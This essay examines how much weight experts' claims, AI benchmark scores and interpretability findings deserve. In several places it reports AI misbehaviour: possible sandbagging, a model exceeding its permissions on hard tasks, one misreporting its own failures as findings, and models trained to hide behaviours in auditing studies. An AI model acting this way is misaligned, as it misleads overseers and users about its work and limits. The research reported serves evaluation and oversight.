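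Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority because he trusts his belief about the pills more than his belief that she is one. But Lackey asks how the advice could seem absurd to him if everything he knew about pills no longer counted. Lackey's objection is stronger, because recognizing that advice is absurd means weighing it against what one already knows. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) gives a different counterexample, in which the layperson and the authority already agree. If an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons, a student who had proved a theorem would have to stop relying on her proof once she learned that her professor also believed the theorem.

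Lackey also worries about people who follow a bad authority. Members of a cult may conscientiously judge that their leaders are reliable, because the cult has shaped how they judge. Someone who relies on a single authority for years also has little reason to collect other evidence, so if she loses faith in that authority, she has nothing to fall back on. This is a risk in AI, where an expert's opinion can go out of date within a year.

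Lackey therefore prefers to think of experts as advisers. An adviser's word is evidence, often very strong, which the listener weighs with everything else, as jurors do when each side in a trial brings its own expert. Advisers must also be able to answer questions. In Lackey's example, an oncologist flatly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen his scans and is only repeating the conclusion of a competent colleague, who gave her no details. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that the oncologist knows it. But Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't have asserted it as an expert, because she could not have answered questions about it.

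A researcher who says that a model is safe but can't say why is worse placed than the oncologist, because she may have no colleague to ask. She can offer only her word, which doesn't by itself justify replacing the listener's judgement with hers. Raz's argument for replacement requires the authority to be right more often than the listener, and someone has to have established that. A researcher's record on test results can establish it. For those results, it makes little practical difference whether the legislator defers to the researcher or treats her as an adviser, because the legislator has almost nothing of her own to weigh against the researcher's word. There is usually no such record for explanations of a model's behaviour or forecasts about models that nobody has built. Raz's argument then doesn't apply, and it is better to treat the expert as an adviser.

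The adviser model has its own weakness in AI. Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how open-minded they are, which a layperson can see even when she can't tell who is right. But the researchers Wen and colleagues tested could all give reasons for their verdicts, and panels of them still did no better than chance.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers an AI system that gives accurate verdicts without reasons. A doctor who replaced her own reasoning with the system's diagnosis would not understand the basis for her conclusion. Lange therefore treats the system's output as one reason among others. In practice, the user should follow it unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the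 system probably did not take into account. These exceptions would be just as sensible for human experts, including AI researchers. They cover much of the public argument about AI, because many of the questions go beyond what anyone has tested and equally qualified people disagree about them.

### Where the listener's opinion of the expert comes from

Total Trust and its rivals are rules for how a listener's credences should relate to an expert's, given what the listener already thinks the expert's opinions indicate. A man convinced that an astrologer's estimates are better than his own can fully satisfy Total Trust towards her. He will then expect her to be more accurate than he is and want her to make his decisions. Dorst and colleagues' theorem shows that these attitudes go together, but it doesn't show that any of them is sensible.

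The listener corrects the weather forecaster's 75% to 70% because of what he believes about her record, and he would still be following the rule if he had misremembered that record. Suppose two legislators hear a researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One thinks such figures rise when the danger rises, so she becomes more worried. The other thinks they mostly depend on which books the researcher has read, so she doesn't change her mind. Both can be consistent. They would need evidence about how reliable such researchers are to settle which of them is right, and the theory doesn't supply any.

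The theory also assumes that the expert has an exact credence in every claim. Pachocki said only "likely" when warning about agents trained for malicious ends, so a listener has to guess a number before applying Total Trust to the warning.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn how far to trust an adviser by trial and error, sometimes deciding themselves and sometimes letting the adviser decide, then comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, this method eventually led to the best policy. They add that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A legislator could try it with forecasts of test results, where a mistake would do little harm, but not with forecasts of catastrophe, because the trials would have to include some catastrophes.

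## How much weight does a report of what an AI can do deserve?

A legislator can score a researcher's forecasts of test results, but she usually cares more about whether a model can process benefit claims or break into a hospital's computers. A capability report is often the best evidence she will get, though how much she can learn from it depends on choices the testers made.

### What goes into a score

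ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, and both scores are correct. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

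The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same bare interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks:

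| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester could have truthfully reported anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for this model. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six results, which makes the model look slightly better than it is.

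ARC Prize also chose which games to use. Anyone can play the public ones, so they may have been in a model's training data. The official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the earlier versions of the test, explains that ARC Prize hides tasks to reduce the risk that a model has been exposed to the answers or that its makers have tuned it to the questions.

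The scoring is also easy to misread. Before the launch, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it, so people who gave up aren't counted. A model's score depends on how many moves it takes compared with that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. "Humans can solve every game" and "the average person scores 48%" can both be true, so a company or a critic can quote the one that supports their case.

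The number of attempts matters as well. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$1 - (1 - p)^k$

A hypothetical model that succeeds at a task one time in twenty has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Whether that counts as being able to do the task depends on the use. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but a benefits office needs the model to be right almost every time.

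### Why "can" is easier to establish than "cannot"

A model can do something if it does it in at least one setup, so one genuine success is enough to show that it can. The claim that a model cannot do something covers every setup, including ones nobody has thought of, and testers try only a few.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a failure that came largely from the test setup. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the official results. OpenAI's researchers found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It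 also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that the official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. But in September ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with an adapted harness that kept the reasoning and condensed the history, and found that the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The legislator can therefore accept OpenAI's main point without relying on OpenAI.

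Suppose a listener's credence that a model can do some task is 0.5, and she thinks that any one setup has a 30% chance of bringing out the ability if it exists. (These numbers are invented.) One failure lowers her credence only to

$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.41$

whereas one genuine success raises it to 1. Failures in five quite different setups would bring it down to about 0.14. Five failures in nearly identical setups would tell her little more than one.

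A model may also fail because it isn't trying. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it could. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warns that measurement is getting harder in general. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A statement that a model can't yet do something dangerous deserves real weight only if capable people with good tools have tried hard to get the model to do it, and the statement applies only to the model they tested.

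A success can overstate a model's ability, for instance if the model had already seen the answer or if people or other software did the hard part. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that its harness raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If so, the combination can finish the games, but the score doesn't show how much of the work the model did. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it built tools including a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize counts that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human testers had no such help.

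The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* applies this criticism to the 99.9%, which seems too harsh. A model that keeps its own reasoning still has to solve the puzzles itself, and OpenAI's products let it keep that reasoning. The adapted score is the better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when someone deploys it well. The standard score is meant for comparing companies, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on it with 79%. But The Decoder describes a dispute about that comparison, over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

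### From the test to the work

OpenAI used its 99.9% score to support a claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, just as efficiently. It called the score a major milestone but did not accept that it showed AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, made the same objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its ability was.

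Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to measure the gap between benchmark scores and job performance on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do in a job: many compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch instead gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

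The best models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues call this a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to copy and still produced a cluttered chart.

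Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so using them as graders could have produced much more favourable results.

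Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hard problems than at understanding what the user wants, which may explain the 17 points. An index can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of two earlier models by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company choosing a coding assistant by the overall figure would have picked the one that was weaker at coding.

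The 17-point gap is uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11, and that the gap between the models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). The standard error would then be about 7.5 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. Epoch is also only one workplace, with its own preferences. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which is sensible for tracking progress but lowers the average score.

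Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index gives models real projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best model met this standard on 15.8% of projects in July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The rise was steep, but well over half the projects still fell short at a time when models were getting nearly full marks on many benchmarks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls such abilities jagged, because a model can match an expert at one part of a job and fall well behind at another.

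### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. It tested reports from people who use AI in their jobs, who might seem able to report on real work directly. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

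Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. The outside experts METR asked for forecasts were further off than the programmers, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The trial was small, and its programmers knew their code so well that an AI assistant had little to add. Most of them also had little experience with Cursor. The result doesn't apply to beginners or to the tools of late 2026.

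METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less. METR considered both figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the trial probably underestimated how much time AI saved.

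The slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a more lasting warning. They were skilled, honest and describing their own work, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. When an expert tells the legislator that AI has doubled her team's output, the legislator should ask whether anyone timed the work.

### Company scores and outside tests

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the same score ARC Prize had measured. A company that misreports a public test is likely to be caught, so what it chooses to put first is a bigger worry than outright falsehood. ARC Prize published the 62.7% alongside the 99.9%. Mowshowitz describes the graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra as "somewhat selected", and some of them compare only OpenAI's own models. According to Marcus, enthusiasts got an early look at GPT-6 Astra and sceptics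 did not, so the first reviews were likely to be favourable.

General praise deserves much less weight than a score. In its announcement, OpenAI credited Astra with handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". The following month, Hong and colleagues found that it performed at the same level as Fable 5.1, and neither produced work that Epoch would have accepted without changes.

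The announcement also reports results from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Such a large drop probably reflects a real improvement, but it is hard to weigh because OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and trained the model, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. A reader can accept that Astra never did so in the test, but predicting that it won't do so elsewhere is an extrapolation.

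Outside testers can do more if companies give them access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

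Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to having resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and evaluators who depend on an invitation may be reluctant to offend the company. The arrangement is still much better than having only the company's account. Readers can check whether a report marks its redactions and whether the evaluators say that the missing material would change their conclusions. A report also comes too late for most decisions if the company has already replaced the model.

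Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that all the winning systems in ARC Prize's competition are open source and run offline, so anyone with the skill and the hardware can run them again without an invitation.

### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof needs even less trust in whoever produced it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem is about two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, they are

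$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of an enormous number of terms. The determinant has a shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows only as a polynomial in the size of the table. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no such shortcut. Their proof rules out every possible way of combining additions and multiplications, which no number of failed attempts could have done.

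Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a computer language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not the author is honest. Ramanujan's colleagues had to judge his unproved results by his record, but readers can accept a proof that passes this check without knowing its author's record.

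A reader still has to trust the kernel, though it is small, many people have examined it, and others have written separate programs that do the same job. The proof could also have gaps, because Lean lets an author leave a step blank with a placeholder or add an assumption. But Lean can also list everything a finished proof assumes, so an outsider can check for these gaps quickly.

The most important thing to check is that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. Lean checks the proof of a statement as written, and small conventions can change what the statement means. For whole numbers from zero up, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the answer has to be another such number. The statement $(n - 1) + 1 = n$ is therefore false in Lean when $n$ is 0. A similar slip in the definition of VP or VNP could replace a famous problem with an easy one. Somebody who knows the field has to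 read the definitions, but that is far less work than checking the proof. Specialists have accepted the result, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important in his field "for now".

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who wrote it. An outsider still depends on the company to say whether a model worked alone, how much help it had from people, how many other problems it failed on and what the attempt cost. Believing the theorem takes almost no trust, but believing that the model found it by itself takes as much trust as believing anything else the company says. Few other kinds of work have a checker as reliable as Lean's kernel. Automated tests catch many but not all errors in computer code, and nothing comparable can check a letter that refuses somebody a benefit.

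### How much the missing mechanism matters

Marcus wrote that, without a clearer sense of what is "under the hood", he felt less confident about what GPT-6 Astra can and can't do. He is right to be less confident about what it can't do. If researchers understood how a model worked, they might be able to show that it lacked something a task requires. Without that knowledge they can only report that their attempts failed, so not knowing the mechanism weakens reports of what a model can't do more than reports of what it can.

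Experts' admission that they don't understand the mechanisms hardly weakens a report of something the model has already done, such as a verified proof or a score from a described setup. Reports of time saved don't depend on understanding the mechanism either, provided somebody measured the time.

The prediction that a model will do as well on different work deserves much less weight when no one understands how the model works, just as a migraine trial in adults is weaker evidence about children. But a benefits office can test the model on its own work without waiting for a theory of neural networks. It can give the model a few hundred old claims, with the decisions removed, and have its own staff grade the answers. This would show fairly well how the model handles ordinary claims, but not how it handles rare ones or applicants who are trying to fool it.

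A non-expert can check a surprising amount of this in about ten minutes:

- **The tester's own page.** ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates scores from the standard and adapted harnesses, so anyone who has read only the 100% can find out that there is another figure.
- **Who ran the test and who graded it.** A company's score on a public test that outsiders have repeated is worth more than its score on a test it wrote itself. If an AI did the grading, it may have favoured work like its own.
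- **Whether the benchmark is any good.** Epoch publishes reviews of benchmarks. Of the eight that Mantell and Stewart mention, one was verified, three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge.
- **What people score, and which people.** The human figure may describe an average member of the public, an expert, or only those who finished.
- **How many tasks and attempts there were.** A lead of a few points on a dozen tasks may be luck, and so may the best of many runs.
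- **For a "cannot", which model and how hard anyone tried.** If a newer model has come out since, the statement may already be wrong.
- **For a machine-checked proof, who has read the formal statement.** A specialist from outside the company is enough.

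## How much weight does a finding about a model's insides deserve?

Marcus wanted a clearer sense of how GPT-6 Astra works inside, and interpretability researchers are trying to provide it. A finding about a model's insides could in principle give outsiders grounds for predicting how the model will behave in situations where nobody has tried it, which no test score can do. Few findings do this yet. Most are much narrower, and an outsider can easily think they show more than they do.

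### Three ways of looking inside

As a model processes text, each layer of neurons produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record activations exactly, but working out what they mean is harder.

The simplest tool is a probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a user is asking for something harmful. They collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations $h$ for each one, and fit a list of weights $v$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

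$s = v \cdot h + b$

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. (The dot means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results.) They measure how well the score sorts new prompts. If it sorts them well, the activations contain information about harmfulness. It is a further inference that the model uses this information. A supermarket receipt may reveal that the shopper owns a cat, but the till makes no use of the fact.

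A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary:

$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$

Each $d$ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each $f$ is the strength of that feature in the current text. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers measure how closely the sum matches the real activations and which texts make each feature active. A person or another AI then reads those texts and infers a name for the feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. When Anthropic's researchers increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

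Features show what is present in a model, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on the way to a single answer. To make the graphs, they built a replacement model in which 30 million features stood in for many of the neurons, and added corrections wherever its numbers differed from the original model's. Then they calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

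The links were measured in the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis that Claude works the same way. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by altering features in Claude itself. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude seemed to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

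### How Claude added 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the 6 and the 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude instead added them using two groups of features side by side. One group estimated the size of the answer and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other group dealt with last digits. One of its features was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these features point to 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

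Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer, and it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. They think Claude learned to do sums through one process and to explain them through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. So a model's own account of its reasoning, even a sensible one, is not an interpretability finding.

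The evidence for the last-digit feature is good. The researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found it active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year. The right year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they swapped the feature for one that handles two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is hard to explain unless the feature helps produce the last digit.

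Lindsey and colleagues report that the technique gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have been planning, or the tool may have missed it. Similarly, when someone looks inside a model for signs of deception and finds none, there may be none, or the tool may have missed them.

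### From a pattern to a promise of safety

Researchers could make claims of very different strength from a study like this:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern goes with a concept | This feature is active when numbers ending in 6 and 9 meet | New examples, and a comparison with a network that cannot have learned the concept |
| Altering the pattern changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Swapping the feature changes the last digit | Experiments on the real model, including similar changes to unrelated features |
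| The pattern is the whole mechanism | Claude adds with these two groups of features and nothing else | The parts do the job alone, the model fails without them, and rival explanations fail |
| The model has a safety property | Claude will add up drug doses correctly | All of the above, and reason to think that the mechanism works the same way wherever people use the model |

A hospital would care most about whether the model adds drug doses correctly, and the addition study hardly helps it judge that. The hospital would learn more by giving the model 10,000 real doses to add.

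Researchers can change a model's behaviour without finding the whole mechanism behind it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many studies for finding parts that affect a behaviour and treating this as a full explanation. The alterations can also be unnatural. To make Claude give a synonym when asked for an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. This shows what can change the model's output, but it is weaker evidence of how the model works without such alterations. OpenAI's work on closing quotation marks came closer to finding a whole mechanism, but only in a small, specially trained model.

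Anthropic announced the Claude research under the headline *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A less catchy headline, limited to what the researchers had shown, might be "Researchers trace some of the steps one Claude model takes on about a quarter of the prompts they tried". Anthropic is more careful in the text of the announcement, where it acknowledges that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

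### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had checked many spots, and some matched by chance. If researchers run 1,000 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 50.

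*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a language model called BERT, whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. An analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews still found activations that went with praise or criticism. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also sorted the sentences better than chance. A standard statistical correction would remove the chance matches. The probe's success is harder to correct for, because even random arithmetic on a sentence preserves some information about its words.

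Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, made copies with random weights, and trained autoencoders on both. They picked 100 random features from each autoencoder. Another AI described each feature from example texts, then used its description to judge whether someone had marked the right words in other texts. A feature scores well on this test if its description is accurate.

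In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained original. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell almost to chance. Together, these results suggest that the test was measuring structure in language rather than what the model had learned. In the later layers, though, the trained model's features responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few. So sparse autoencoders can find things that a model has learned, but a high score doesn't show that they have.

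*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations quite well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

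None of this means interpretability findings are usually false. Lindsey and colleagues altered Claude, which gives much better evidence than a well-scored description does. But an outsider who reads that researchers have found a "deception feature" should ask whether they ran the same analysis on a random network.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful. In a test reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. They fitted the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with tricks that weren't in the first set. The team expected autoencoders to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because a few clean concepts should carry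 over better than thousands of raw activations.

The opposite happened. An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, so a random harmful prompt almost always got a higher score than a random harmless one. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training prompts. With about 20 features, the detectors did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

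The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Autoencoders had already helped find a mistake in the data. One feature responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting mistakes like this also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understated the usefulness of autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting such mistakes. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the result more believable. But two of them also worked on the Google DeepMind comparison, so the studies aren't fully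 independent.

Amodei was far more hopeful in April 2025. He counted autoencoders among the field's advances and said he would bet strongly that, within five to ten years, interpretability would be able to diagnose problems reliably, even in very advanced AI. The difference is partly about how to judge a method. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders did a job better than the alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues think a method, like a microscope, is best judged by what it discovers. That may be right for scientists, who can argue over whether a discovery is real, but Google DeepMind's standard suits outsiders better because they can't take part in that argument.

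### One small network with 45,543 explanations

Even when a finding passes every check, a different finding might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network could do this by testing that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also test for the first input without the second and for the second without the first, and accept either.

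The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible explanation of a certain kind. They found 85 different parts of it that each gave all the right answers on its own. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

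These are toy networks, and the problem may be less severe in language models. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once allowed fewer explanations, and language models learn far more. But part of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 parts that worked. Large networks also have backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when researchers switch off one part, another may take over, so an important part can look unimportant.

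Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it is a problem that several explanations can fit the same model. Physicists use two versions of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. If an explanation helps people predict and control a model, perhaps it needn't be the only one. This seems right for the prompts researchers have tested. It is less reassuring to a regulator who wants to know about untested prompts, because explanations that agree on all the tested prompts may disagree on a new one.

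### Can these tools find a hidden flaw?

The best case for looking inside a model is that its answers might not be truthful. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that a model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so researchers should be able to find it there. Amodei describes a blind exercise in which Anthropic tried this. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

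This was a real success, since the teams didn't know the answer. But they knew there was something to find, and because they could also question the model, their success doesn't show how much examining its insides added.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't look inside the model. That tool had a helper model write many document openings for the target model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed what the target would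 not admit in conversation.

Tools that look inside a model helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the flaw from documents describing it and had been trained fairly weakly not to confess it. They made almost no difference for models that had learned the flaw from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any kind of model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which is known for interpretability and would presumably have preferred a better result.

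One explanation is that the investigator could learn enough from what the models said. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling what models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false rule. An AI analyst saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the other ninety.

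When the models were truthful, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were silent or misleading, one family of tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools calculate how much the answer would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. The most celebrated methods, autoencoders and circuit tracing (the method behind attribution graphs), gave no reliable benefit. So looking inside a model can help where help is most needed, but in these experiments it helped only a little.

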